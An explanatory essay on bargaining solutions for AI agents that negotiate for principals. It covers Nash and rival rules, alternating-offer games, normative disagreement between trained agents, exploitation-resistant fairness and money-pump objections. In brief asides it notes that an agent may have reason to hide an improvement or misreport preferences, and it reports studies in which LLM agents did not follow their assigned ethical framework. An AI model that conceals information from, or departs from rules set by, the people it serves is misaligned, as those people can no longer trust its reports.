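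Risk aversion has the same effect as a lower weight. Suppose Alice values money linearly and Bob's utility is the square root of his dollars. The ordinary Nash product is *x*√(100 − *x*), and it gives Alice two thirds of the money. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, 2024) gives the general formula: if the two sides' utilities for *x* dollars are *x*^*p* and *x*^*q*, the first side's share is *p*/(*p* + *q*). A principal who reports a utility function to a shared agent therefore has a reason to appear less risk-averse than it is.

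The same paper derives the weighted rule without independence of irrelevant alternatives. It starts from Weber's law, a finding from psychology that people notice a change only if it exceeds some fraction of what they started with. Suppose Alice notices changes of at least 2% in her gain, and Bob notices changes of at least 4% in his. Alice can keep asking for more as long as an increase she would notice reduces Bob's gain by no more than 4%, the most he will tolerate. Bob makes demands in the same way. When both thresholds are small, the two sides' demands meet at a weighted Nash solution, and each side's weight is proportional to the other's threshold. Here Alice's weight is 2/3, because she is more sensitive to small changes. When the thresholds are large, the result can differ from Nash's.

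### Every interior point has its own weights

Geometric weights can pick out deals that linear weights can't, such as a lottery between plans B and C. With geometric aggregation, a 50–50 lottery between the two is the single best outcome when ψ = 3/16. Plan B is best for any ψ from 0.375 to 0.6, and each of the other lotteries on the frontier is best at its own value of ψ.

This holds for every point on the frontier of a convex feasible set at which both sides gain something. For example, the 50–50 lottery gives Alice 3 and Bob 6.5. The line that touches the frontier there has linear weights of 1/3 and 2/3, so Alice's term in the weighted sum is 1 and Bob's is about 4.33. Alice's term is 3/16 of the total, so the geometric weights that select the lottery are 3/16 and 13/16. Choosing a point along the line means dividing a fixed total between the two terms, just like dividing $100. The geometric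 rule divides it in proportion to the geometric weights, which gives the lottery again. Every feasible point lies on or below the line, so no other feasible point does as well.

As a formula, if a frontier point gives gains *g*₁ and *g*₂ and has linear weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, then

ψ = *w*₁*g*₁ / (*w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂).

The same argument works for more than two parties. Like the linear weights, the geometric weights are chosen to fit a deal that someone has already picked, but fixed geometric weights are safer to apply to later choices. If both weights are positive and some reachable outcome benefits both parties, the rule never picks a deal in which either party gains nothing, since that would make the product zero.

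### Not knowing who one is

Some critics of linear aggregation interpret the geometric weights as probabilities. In this interpretation, someone chooses a plan without knowing whether they are Alice or Bob, with an even chance of being either. Taking the ordinary average of the two utilities gives linear aggregation with equal weights. A geometric expectation instead raises each utility to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. For plan B, this gives √6 × √5, or about 5.5. Unequal probabilities give the weighted Nash solution.

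Each person still uses ordinary expected utility for lotteries. A coin toss between A and C is worth 5 to Alice and 4 to Bob, so its geometric expectation is √20, or about 4.5. Also multiplying across the toss's two results would give zero, because each result leaves someone with nothing.

This interpretation gives the weights a meaning, but it doesn't explain why the person should multiply utilities. Someone who followed expected utility theory and had a common scale for the two lives would take the ordinary average. The case for multiplying is stronger without a common scale, because the choice that maximizes the ordinary average then depends on arbitrary units. The choice that maximizes the geometric expectation doesn't depend on those units, though it still depends on where each person's zero is.

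Utilitarians, who want the largest total, and egalitarians, who want to help whoever is worst off, would both choose plan B, the Nash solution, if they accepted the rescaling used in the proof. On that scale, B gives each side 1, no feasible outcome has a larger total, and none gives the worse-off side more than 1. Neither group has an independent reason to accept this scale, though, because it comes from the Nash solution.

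### Alternating offers

So far, the Nash product is a recommendation, but separate agents haggle without an arbitrator to compute it. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a research program that Nash began in 1953. It tests a bargaining solution by modeling a negotiation as a game and checking whether rational players would reach that solution.

The best-known game of this kind is Ariel Rubinstein's from 1982. Alice proposes a division of $1. Bob either accepts or makes the next proposal one period later. They continue taking turns until someone accepts. Waiting one period multiplies the value of any deal by δ, a number slightly below 1. Rubinstein looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is a best reply to the other's at every point of the game. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

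Let *x* be the share that whoever is proposing can keep. If Bob refuses, he becomes the proposer and gets *x* one period later, which is worth δ*x* to him now. Alice therefore has to offer him δ*x*, and she offers no more than that. She keeps 1 − δ*x*, which must equal *x*, so

*x* = 1/(1 + δ).

Alice gets about 53 cents if δ is 0.9 and 50.25 cents if it is 0.99. As δ approaches 1, her advantage from going first disappears and the split approaches the Nash solution. In equilibrium, Bob accepts the first offer, so nobody waits.

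The same thing happens on frontiers that are not straight lines. Suppose Alice's proposals would give the two sides utilities *u*₁ and *u*₂, and Bob's would give them *v*₁ and *v*₂. Each proposer offers the other side just enough that it gains nothing by waiting, so *v*₁ = δ*u*₁ and *u*₂ = δ*v*₂. The two proposals therefore have the same Nash product, *u*₁*u*₂ = *v*₁*v*₂. They lie on opposite sides of the point on the frontier where the product is highest, and they converge to that point as δ approaches 1. In the three-option example, if δ is 0.9, Alice opens with a lottery that has about a 93% chance of B and a 7% chance of A. If δ is 0.99, the chance of B is over 99%.

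When the two sides are unequally impatient, the deal approaches a weighted Nash solution as the time between offers shrinks. If Alice and Bob lose value at rates ρ₁ and ρ₂ per unit of time, Alice's share of the dollar approaches ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂). If Bob loses value twice as fast as Alice, she gets two thirds. Faster software wouldn't remove this advantage, because the share depends only on the ratio of the two rates.

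Fear of a breakdown can replace impatience as the reason to agree. Suppose neither side minds waiting, but after each refusal there is a small chance that an outside event ends the talks for good. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that the impatience and breakdown versions of the game both lead to a Nash solution as the pressure to agree becomes negligible. The breakdown version gives the two sides equal weights, since both face the same risk, and its disagreement point is whatever they get after a breakdown.

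These results depend on the details of the game. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein also describe a version in which each side pays a fixed cost per round instead of losing a percentage. If Alice goes first and has the lower cost, she gets the whole dollar. If her cost is higher, she gets only as much as one round costs Bob. Agents that pay a fixed price for every message may be closer to this case than to Rubinstein's. If three players take turns and δ is at least 1/2, any division of the money can be an equilibrium.

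An older argument, from the economist Frederik Zeuthen in 1930, gives another reason to expect bargainers to choose the deal with the largest Nash product. Suppose Bob insists on plan B and Alice insists on a coin toss between A and B, which is worth 8 to her and 2.5 to him. By giving in, Alice would get 6 instead of 8, so she should hold out only if the risk of ending up with nothing is below 25%. Bob would get 2.5 instead of 5, so he can tolerate a risk of up to 50%. Zeuthen proposed that the side that can tolerate less risk gives way, so Alice concedes and they settle on B. Under this rule, the proposal with the larger Nash product always wins.

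### Short lists and no lotteries

Everything so far assumes that the agents can randomize between deals or divide something finely enough. In practice, many agents choose from a short list of contracts, and a purchasing department may not accept a supplier chosen at random. Nakamura studies bargaining where randomizing is invalid or prohibited, so the feasible set need not be convex.

The product can still rank a finite list, and sometimes it does better than a weighted sum. In the earlier variant where plan B gives each side only 4, no weights select B if lotteries are unavailable. But B's product is 16, against 0 for A and C, so the Nash rule picks it. (With lotteries, a coin toss between A and C would give 5 and 4, which is better for Alice and no worse for Bob.)

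The Nash product can also fail to pick a single deal. If the only two plans give the sides (6, 5) and (5, 6), both have a product of 30. If a rule must pick one outcome, symmetry requires that outcome to give both sides the same utility. Only no deal does that, and it is worse for both sides than either plan. Nakamura lets a solution contain several outcomes, but then the agents still have to choose between them. The machine is a harder case. Without a lottery, one firm gets it and the other gets nothing, so both assignments have a product of zero, the same as leaving the machine unused.

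Nash's proof also fails. When plan B gives each side 4, rescaling moves plan B to (1, 1) and plan A to (2.5, 0), which is above the line that should bound the whole set. Nash's four axioms in their original form no longer single out the product.

Haggling becomes unpredictable too. If two players can divide a dollar only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report that any division can be the outcome of an equilibrium. Waiting one period then costs less than a cent, which is the smallest concession anyone can make. They think people usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than costs of delay, so the problem should rarely arise. The opposite seems more likely for software that exchanges offers in seconds over three possible contracts.

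Economists have studied short lists specifically, for instance in *Bargaining over a finite set of alternatives* (2011). Some later rules use only each side's ranking of the options, which is easier to obtain from a principal than utilities. In the three-option example, rankings are enough to single out plan B, the only plan that is nobody's last choice.

In 2023, Dave de Jonge, a researcher in automated negotiation, modeled bargaining over a finite list of deals as a game in which each agent decides how far to concede. The game usually has several equilibria, and he selects among them by assuming that an agent will play each side equally often. He concludes that self-interested agents should in most cases agree on the deal with the largest sum of utilities, rather than the largest product. The equal-roles assumption may suit a negotiating program that buys for some clients and sells for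 others, if its developer can measure their gains on a common scale. But Bob's agent always negotiates for Bob, so he can't count on a role reversal to make up for a loss in this deal.

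## Which other rules are there, and what if two agents use different ones?

Maximizing the product of gains is the only rule that satisfies all four of Nash's axioms, so every other rule breaks at least one. Three alternatives are well known, each based on a different idea of a fair compromise. Two agents that follow different rules can fail to agree even when both are willing to cooperate.

### Three alternatives to the product

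The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain, meaning its gain from the best deal that leaves the other side no worse off than no deal. In the three-option example, the maximums are 10 for Alice and 8 for Bob. Plan B gives Alice 60% of hers and Bob 62.5% of his, so the rule shifts the outcome slightly in Alice's favor. The result is a lottery with a 2.4% chance of plan A and otherwise plan B, which gives Alice about 6.10 and Bob about 4.88 on average, or 61% of each maximum.

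Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that this is the only rule for two parties that satisfies four axioms. They kept Nash's axioms of Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. Suppose the options change so that Alice can get at least as much as before at every level of Bob's utility, while the most Bob could get stays the same. Monotonicity requires that Alice doesn't end up with less.

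The egalitarian rule gives both sides the same gain. In the example, it picks a lottery with an 8/9 chance of plan B and a 1/9 chance of plan C, which gives each side about 5.33. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) shows that, given other weak axioms, only egalitarian rules satisfy a stronger form of monotonicity, in which better options never hurt anyone. However, the rule needs comparable utilities. If we multiply all of Bob's utilities by 10, the rule picks a lottery with an 81% chance of plan A, and Bob gets only 0.93 on his original scale.

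The relative utilitarian rule rescales each side's utility so that failing to reach a deal is worth 0 and the best outcome that side could get is worth 1. It then picks the deal with the largest sum. Plan B scores 0.6 + 0.625 = 1.225, while A and C each score 1, so the rule picks plan B.

*Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato, 2007) derives this rule by imagining an arbitrator who ranks whole rules instead of single deals. Its distinctive axiom is that the arbitrator considers "always give Alice everything" exactly as good as "always give Bob everything." The arbitrator must also prefer rules that are better for everyone, and must value a random choice between rules at the probability-weighted average of their values. Critics of linear aggregation would reject this last condition, since it makes a coin toss between those two rules no better than either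 one.

Relative utilitarianism also uses a weighted sum, with weights that change with the options, so all divisions of the $100 tie again. Pivato avoids such ties by considering only frontiers with no straight segments. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules divide the $100 evenly, as the Nash rule does.

The rules almost agree in the three-option example, but they come apart if Bob has another customer worth 3 to him.

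| Rule | What it looks for | Alice and Bob, no outside offer | Alice and Bob, Bob's outside offer worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest product of gains | 6 and 5 | 5 and 5.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of the maximum gains | 6.10 and 4.88 | 4.32 and 5.84 |
| Egalitarian | Equal gains | 5.33 and 5.33 | 3.33 and 6.33 |
| Relative utilitarian | Largest sum of the fractions | 6 and 5 | 6 and 5 |

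With the outside offer, Alice would prefer the relative utilitarian rule and Bob the egalitarian one.

### Do deals that nobody will sign matter?

Suppose a regulator bans plan A. Alice has now lost every deal she preferred to plan B, while Bob can still hold out for plan C. Before the ban, Alice could offer to stop insisting on A if Bob stopped insisting on C. Now she has nothing to trade, but the Nash rule still picks plan B, the best outcome she could get. It seems odd that the ban doesn't change her result, and this is the main objection to independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the ban does change the result. The most Alice could hope for falls to 6, and the rule gives her 4.36 and Bob 5.82.

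Defenders of the axiom can reply that removing plan A shouldn't affect what Bob concedes, because he gains nothing from it and was never going to sign it. There is also a practical reason to ignore such plans, which is that an agent could otherwise gain by adding plans that favor its principal but that the other side would never accept. Suppose Alice's agent finds a version of plan A that gives Alice 12 instead of 10 and still gives Bob nothing. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, Alice's utility rises to 6.67 and Bob's falls to 4.44. The Nash rule still selects plan B until plan A is worth more than 12 to Alice. Above that, a lottery between A and B has a larger product of utilities than B alone, so A is no longer irrelevant.

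The same change to plan A shows a limit of monotonicity. Stastny and colleagues state in an appendix that raising a payoff never hurts anyone under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules, but can under the Nash rule or the simple sum of utilities. This does not hold for Kalai–Smorodinsky, because improving plan A lowers Bob's payoff by about 0.4. Under the simple sum, Bob loses his entire payoff because plan A's total of 12 exceeds plan B's 11. Kalai and Smorodinsky's axiom protects only the side whose options improve.

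The Nash rule offers even less protection. Suppose the firms find a way to make plan C worth 4 to Alice instead of 0, without changing its value to Bob. No plan has become worse for her, but the Nash rule now picks a lottery with a 5/6 chance of C and a 1/6 chance of A, and her utility falls from 6 to 5. Relative utilitarianism picks C, which gives her 4. Her utility rises from 6.10 to 6.25 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and from 5.33 to 5.71 under the egalitarian rule. If Alice's agent expects the Nash rule, it has a reason to hide the improvement.

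There is a case against monotonicity, although it sounds like common sense. The improvement also lets Alice help Bob while giving up less. Moving from plan B toward the old plan C, she gave up 2 points for every point Bob gained. On the new frontier, she gives up only 0.75. A rule that responds to such trade-offs will sometimes move toward Bob. Alice's higher utility for C also means only that C now compares better with a gamble between A and no deal, and it's not obvious that this entitles her to a larger share.

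Nakamura proposes a middle position, which first rescales the two sides' outcomes so that their best possible outcomes are equal. If removing some options leaves these best outcomes equal, the rule must still choose the same deal, provided it is available. This condition doesn't apply when plan A is banned, because the ban lowers Alice's best outcome but not Bob's. Both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rules satisfy the condition, as do many rules between them. All of these rules score a deal by a weighted product of the fractions the two sides receive. Nash always uses equal weights, while Kalai–Smorodinsky uses whichever weights give the deal its lowest score, so only the smaller fraction counts.

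Nakamura adds that the objection to Nash's axiom is no longer convincing if an arbitrator already has a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes by everyone's utilities. The objection is based on the assumption that a rule should reflect bargaining power, but someone designing a shared agent for Alice and Bob may not want the rule to do that.

### Gains and sacrifices

Even two people who accept the same axioms can disagree about how to apply them. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff recalls negotiating over how to divide a $5 million saving with a company that was 2,000 times the size of his own and eventually bought it. The larger company asked for $4 million, arguing that money mattered less to it, so it needed more dollars to gain as much. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little, the larger company could easily give up $4 million.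 The larger company wanted equal gains, while Nalebuff's side wanted equal sacrifices, measured from the best deal each could imagine.

Nalebuff shows that Nash's axioms have the same ambiguity. Suppose Abe and Bea divide a serving of broccoli, and Bea wants all of it but Abe has no use for more than two thirds. Nash's axioms give each of them half when applied to gains over no deal. When applied to sacrifices, measured from the share each wants, they give Abe one third and Bea two thirds. Nalebuff weakens independence of irrelevant alternatives and finds that any efficient rule that gives the same answer for gains and sacrifices must lie between relative utilitarianism and Kalai–Smorodinsky.

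Experiments don't settle whether people naturally favor equal sacrifices or equal gains. Nalebuff cites one from 1974 in which people dividing tokens came closer to equal sacrifices, and one from 1979 in which eight of nine results were at or near equal gains. A negotiator can usually find a respectable rule that supports its own demand. An agent that can argue well for its principal should be even better at this, so agreeing on a rule may be no easier than agreeing on a deal.

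### Which compromises people choose

If most people shared one idea of a good compromise, agents could use it as a common starting point. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people's judgments fit the sum of utilities or the Nash product. They asked adults in the United States to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equally large groups, and to pick the "best compromise." The proposals might shorten waiting times or journeys, lengthen lives, or lower the cost of a medical visit.

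In one scenario, a proposal lowers the cost of a visit by $51 for each of three groups. Another lowers it by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two. The second proposal has the larger sum of savings, 203 against 153, but the first has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201.

The main experiment used 18 scenarios in which the two rules gave different answers, and collected 216 responses in each of four conditions. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart in which area represented the sum, a chart in which volume represented the product, or both charts.

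| | Numbers only | With charts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the proposal with the largest product | 54% | 67–76% |
| Chose the proposal with the largest sum | 17% | 11–18% |

With three proposals, random guessing would have given 33%. The preference for the product also held when the product was compared with a rule that helps the worst-off group most, and with sums that include a penalty for inequality, except where the penalized sum gave the same result as the product.

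Without charts, though, participants found the task hard, and only 42% chose the proposal that both rules favored. The groups' outcomes were also in the same units, such as dollars or days, so the experiment didn't test the product's main theoretical advantage, that it works without a common scale. And participants judged a compromise between other people, which is good evidence about what someone might want from a shared agent, but weaker evidence about what Bob's firm would accept when its own money is at stake.

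How often the sum and product rules disagree depends on the cases. They disagreed in 17% of randomly generated scenarios when outcomes could be any whole number from 1 to 101, but in at most 1% of cases in two existing datasets of human judgments.

Moore and colleagues also gave the scenarios to language models. A 2023 version of GPT-4 favored the product over the sum even more strongly than people did. But when both rules agreed, GPT-4 chose their common answer significantly more often than chance in only one of the main experiment's four conditions. In that condition, the researchers had described how to calculate the product. Smaller models came closer to guessing. These models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

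Later tests have not found a stable rule either. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how people, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B allocate goods. Every model's choices differed significantly from people's, mainly in how much weight they gave to making everyone equally well off. GPT-4o's choices were the closest to people's. With more goods to allocate, the other three models often proposed allocations that fit no clear standard of fairness or efficiency.

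A model may not follow the rule it is assigned. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), pairs of agents built on Llama 3.3 or Qwen 2.5 negotiated how to divide a hospital's resources among eight patients. One agent could consult documents about an assigned ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism, but it did not consistently choose the allocations that were best by that framework.

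More recent models sometimes fall back on equal division. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash negotiated over shared resources for their projects. In 12.5% of rounds, both agents asked for the same amount of a resource, and 48.8% of those rounds had a wasteful outcome. The projects had different needs, so equal amounts didn't produce equal gains. An agent must learn what the other side needs before it can apply any of the rules in this section.

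### When cooperative agents clash

Agents that apply a rule consistently can still face what Stastny and colleagues call normative disagreement. This arises when the companies that trained the agents chose different but reasonable welfare functions, even if neither agent is selfish.

Whether using different rules causes trouble depends on the game. In a classic example, two people want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Bach gives them 3 and 2, Stravinsky gives them 2 and 3, and going to different concerts gives both 0. Because the game is symmetric, every welfare function that treats the players impartially recommends a fair coin toss, provided they can both see the coin.

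Now suppose Bach gives them 4 and 1, and Stravinsky gives both of them 2. Maximizing the sum of utilities selects Bach, by 5 to 4. The egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky. The Nash rule selects a fair coin toss between the two, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. Stastny and colleagues call such games asymmetric bargaining problems. Welfare functions can still exclude some outcomes here. For example, no impartial function would select (1, 11) over (15, 10). But several reasonable outcomes may remain.

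The researchers trained simple game-playing agents with two learning algorithms. In one, called LOLA, each agent takes into account how its behavior will affect what the other learns. LOLA has no built-in welfare function, though its behavior may end up fitting one. The other algorithm, a version of tit-for-tat, learns one way of playing that maximizes a chosen welfare function and another that punishes the opponent. It switches to punishment when the opponent seems to defect. For its welfare function, the researchers used either the sum of utilities or that sum minus a penalty for unequal rewards.

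The agents played repeated versions of four games. Two, the prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, each have one obvious cooperative outcome. The others were the asymmetric concert game and a bargaining version of the coin game. In the bargaining version, a red and a blue player move around a grid. They can collect one kind of coin only by stepping on it together, which produces the largest total reward but benefits one player more. Each player can also collect, on its own, coins of its own color. A rule that penalizes inequality lets the disadvantaged player occasionally collect its own coins without retaliation.

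Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the first two games. In the bargaining games, they did somewhat worse than agents trained together even when they used the same welfare function, and much worse when they used different ones. In the concert game, they could keep going to different concerts without either agent treating this as defection. In the coin game, an agent could mistake the other's idea of fairness for cheating and punish it.

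The researchers scored each result using whichever welfare function rated it more favorably, on a scale from 0 for a complete breakdown to 1 for the best possible result. In the bargaining coin game, two separately trained agents that both maximized the sum scored 0.82. When the first player maximized the sum and the second penalized inequality, the score fell to 0.12. When the players swapped rules, it was 0.92. A likely explanation is that each agent's rule favored that agent in the first mixed pairing and the other agent in the second.

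As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave an agent several acceptable welfare functions. If its opponent seems to be following a different function, the agent picks again from its own set. It punishes only behavior it still considers defection. In the pairing that scored 0.12, making the second player flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the first player flexible raised it to 0.91. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets shared no function.

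A flexible agent is at a disadvantage against a stubborn one because it ends up following the stubborn agent's rule. Each company would therefore like the other's agent to be the flexible one. If both agents insist on their own rule, the original conflict between the rules remains. The experiments also made the problem easier by letting the tit-for-tat agents know each other's rewards exactly.

### Accepting a bad deal without rewarding it

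An agent can accept some deals it considers unfair and still discourage exploitation. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, a post by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes that an agent should accept such a deal only if the other side also gets less than it would from the deal the agent considers fair.

Yudkowsky's example is a prisoner's dilemma played four times. The players get 12 each if both always cooperate and 8 each if both always defect. Suppose the first player considers (12, 12) fair, but the second sincerely considers (11, 13) fair. If the first player accepted (11, 13), other players would learn to claim the same idea of fairness. The first player can safely accept (10, 11) instead, because the second then gets less than the 12 it would have got from the first player's fair deal. Both do worse than under either fair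 deal, but better than if both always defected.

Each agent prepares a list of fallback deals that are worse for both sides than the deal it considers fair. Yudkowsky's illustration begins with (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). If the two agents' ideas of fairness are similar enough, they should find a deal that both lists allow.

In a comment, Armstrong suggested a simpler rule, under which each side gets what the other considers fair for it. Suppose Alice's agent uses Kalai–Smorodinsky and Bob's uses the egalitarian rule. Alice then gets the 5.33 that Bob's agent considers fair for her, and Bob gets the 4.88 that Alice's agent considers fair for him. They could reach this point with a lottery that mostly selects plan B but has about a 6% chance of no deal. Plan B itself would be better for both, but Yudkowsky's principle would require each agent to reject it, because it gives that agent's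 principal less, and the other side more, than the deal that agent considers fair.

In the asymmetric concert game, if one player insists on Bach and the other on Stravinsky, Armstrong's rule gives them 2 and 1. This matches the limit derived by Stastny and colleagues, who showed that when two uncompromising policies clash, neither player can get more than the smaller of the amounts the two rules would give it. A policy that does better against other rules must give up some protection against exploitation. Without a fallback like Armstrong's, the players can do far worse, for example by punishing each other forever.

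Armstrong's rule has its own weakness. Bob's payoff depends only on what Alice's agent considers fair, so Bob's agent neither gains nor loses by demanding more for him. A small error, or a slight wish to see Alice lose, could be enough to make it demand more. Yudkowsky's version gives Bob's agent a reason to be fair, because Bob's payoff falls as its demands grow.

That incentive leaves both sides worse off when both are sincere. *Cooperative Oracles*, which turns the proposal into a formal procedure, works through a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0. Each player thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. It will allow the other at most 0.8, and it lowers that limit by 0.1 for every unit its own payoff falls short of 1.1. Both end up with about 0.77, whereas Armstrong's rule would give them 0.8 each, and they could have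 had 1 each if they had agreed on what was fair.

An agent facing a single take-it-or-leave-it offer can apply the same principle by randomizing whether it accepts. In an example from Shlomi, a fair deal would give each side $10, but the proposer offers a deal that gives itself $15 and the agent $4. The agent should accept slightly less than two thirds of the time. The proposer then expects slightly less than $10, so it would have done better to propose the fair deal. This works only if the proposer knows about the policy in advance and believes that the agent will follow it even when that means refusing.

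The agent must also know what the deal is worth to the other side, including what that side could do elsewhere. Yudkowsky warns that selling a buyer half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price does not deter the buyer if it can get the rest next door on the same terms. A purchasing agent could get around the policy this way by splitting its orders among many suppliers.

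## What does giving up a linear objective cost?

An agent that maximizes the Nash product would rather toss a fair coin for the machine than give it outright to either firm, and expected utility theory rules out this preference. Such an agent may reconsider its decisions as events unfold, and it can lose money each time.

### The independence axiom

The Nash agent violates independence, the axiom that mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two lotteries doesn't change which of the two an agent prefers. The usual argument for independence is that the agent's choice matters only if the third lottery doesn't come up, and in that case the agent should want whichever of the other two it prefers.

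*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* gives a short proof that preferring the coin toss violates this axiom. Giving the machine to Alice is the same as tossing a coin and letting her win on both heads and tails. The fair toss differs only on tails, when Bob gets the machine. If the agent prefers the fair toss to giving Alice the machine, then by independence it must prefer Bob having the machine to Alice having it. But the agent also prefers the fair toss to giving Bob the machine, so by the same reasoning it must prefer Alice having it, which is a contradiction. The proof covers every rule that picks an efficient outcome and gives both sides equal utility in symmetric problems, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules violate independence too.

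The practical problem arises after the coin toss. Suppose Alice wins. If the agent then recalculates the Nash product, it gets 0 for giving her the machine and 1/4 for tossing again, so it tosses again. If each toss costs a cent, the agent keeps paying and nobody ever gets the machine.

### Atlanta or Boston

Some critics of linear aggregation accept the violation and defend it with an example about a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city. Suppose their utilities are as follows, where failing to agree gives each of them 0.

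| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If California were not an option, they would choose Boston. Moving to Atlanta instead would raise Alice's utility by 50% but cut Bob's by 50%.

With the offer pending, they plan to go to California if it comes and must choose a fallback in case it doesn't. Choosing Atlanta as the fallback gives Alice an expected utility of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 and Bob 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, for a product of 18.48. Choosing Boston gives them 2 and 8.8, for a product of 17.6. So they choose Atlanta, which raises Alice's expected utility by 10% relative to Boston and lowers Bob's by less than 5%. Adding the same 80% chance of California to both options has reversed their preference, which violates independence.

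The standard objection is that someone could run a money pump on the couple, meaning a series of trades that they accept one at a time but that together leave them worse off for certain. Suppose they first plan on Boston if there is no offer, then pay a broker a cent to change the plan to Atlanta. A week later, no offer has come. If they compare the two cities afresh, Boston has the larger product, so they pay another cent to change back and have spent two cents to return to their original plan. If the offer had come, they would have spent one cent and moved to California, as they would have done anyway.

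Defenders reply that the couple would refuse the second trade. Bob accepted Atlanta in exchange for a policy that gave him a good chance at California, and the chance was real even though he didn't get California. Agents that decide this way are called updateless. They choose the policy that looks best before the news arrives and then follow it, even if the news would favor a different choice.

Defenders apply the same reasoning to plans that nobody made. Suppose the couple accepted the California job without discussing the other cities, and the employer then withdrew the offer. On this view they should still move to Atlanta, because they would have agreed to do so if they had considered that possibility in advance.

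This makes the answer depend on how far back they imagine agreeing. Suppose that earlier, Bob had only a 40% chance of his offer, and Alice had a 40% chance of an offer in Denver, worth 8 to her and 4 to Bob. Then a plan to choose Boston if neither offer comes has a product of about 28.2, compared with 27.6 for a plan to choose Atlanta. Bob can now argue for Boston on the same principle Alice uses to argue for Atlanta.

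Another response is to describe the outcomes more finely. If "Atlanta after Bob had a good chance at California" is a different outcome from plain "Atlanta," the couple can rank it higher without violating any axiom. But this approach can excuse almost any pattern of choices, so the axiom would no longer rule out much. Others say that a couple has no preferences of its own, only a procedure for making decisions, and that a procedure need not satisfy the axioms. That may be right, but the couple still loses the same two cents if its procedure leads it to accept the broker's trades.

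### Agreeing before or after the uncertainty resolves

The two firms face a similar problem when they divide $100 whose value to one of them is uncertain. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Alice values each dollar at 4 or at 1. Bob always values a dollar at 1, and failing to agree is worth 0 to each of them.

If they bargain after the toss, the Nash rule splits the money evenly either way. Alice gets 200 in the high state and 50 in the low state, so her expected utility is 125, and Bob's is 50.

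If they bargain before the toss, they can agree to send the money where it is worth most. The Nash rule then gives Alice all $100 in the high state and Bob all $100 in the low state. Their expected utilities are 200 and 50, with a product of 10,000 instead of 6,250. Compared with waiting, Alice gains 75 and Bob is no worse off. A slightly different early deal would leave both better off. For example, if Alice gets $95 in the high state and nothing in the low state, she expects 190 and Bob expects 52.5.

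A fixed weighted sum gives the same result at both times. With a weight of 0.3 on Alice's utility, an agent gives her everything in the high state and Bob everything in the low state, whether it decides before or after the toss. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that essentially only such rules have this property. He used a condition called linearity. Suppose the parties will face problem *S* with probability *p* and problem *T* otherwise. If *pS* + (1 − *p*)*T* stands for all the expected utilities they can reach by planning for both cases, a linear rule μ satisfies

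μ(*pS* + (1 − *p*)*T*) = *p*μ(*S*) + (1 − *p*)μ(*T*).

Myerson's first theorem is that a linear rule whose choices are Pareto optimal must maximize a weighted sum with fixed weights.

In the coin example, a plan that covers both states is efficient only if its splits maximize a weighted sum of utilities with the same weights in each state. In the high state, a dollar is worth four times as much to Alice, so an even split maximizes the sum only if her weight is 1/5. In the low state, an even split requires her weight to be 1/2. Because these weights differ, splitting evenly in both states wastes value, although each split is efficient by itself.

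Under the Nash rule, an early agreement can also hurt one side. Suppose that on heads there is only one possible project, worth 60 to Alice and 20 to Bob, and on tails they divide $100 that both value linearly. If they wait, they split the money evenly on tails, and their expected utilities are 55 and 35. If they agree in advance, the rule gives Bob $70 on tails to make up for the project, and each side expects 45, so Alice would rather wait. Similarly, the husband in the couple would do better to put off the discussion until he knows about the job.

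A bargaining rule is concave if agreeing early never hurts anyone. By Myerson's second theorem, a concave rule that also satisfies Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. The egalitarian rule benefits both sides in the coin example, but it requires a common scale for their utilities.

Perles and Maschler (1981), in *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game*, found a rule that doesn't need a common scale and under which both sides always prefer an immediate agreement to waiting. The rule works as if two negotiators started at opposite ends of the Pareto frontier and moved toward each other in small steps, with one side's loss times the other's gain being the same for every step. It picks the point where they meet. In the coin example, an early agreement gives Alice $75 in the high state and nothing in the low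 state, and both sides prefer this to waiting.

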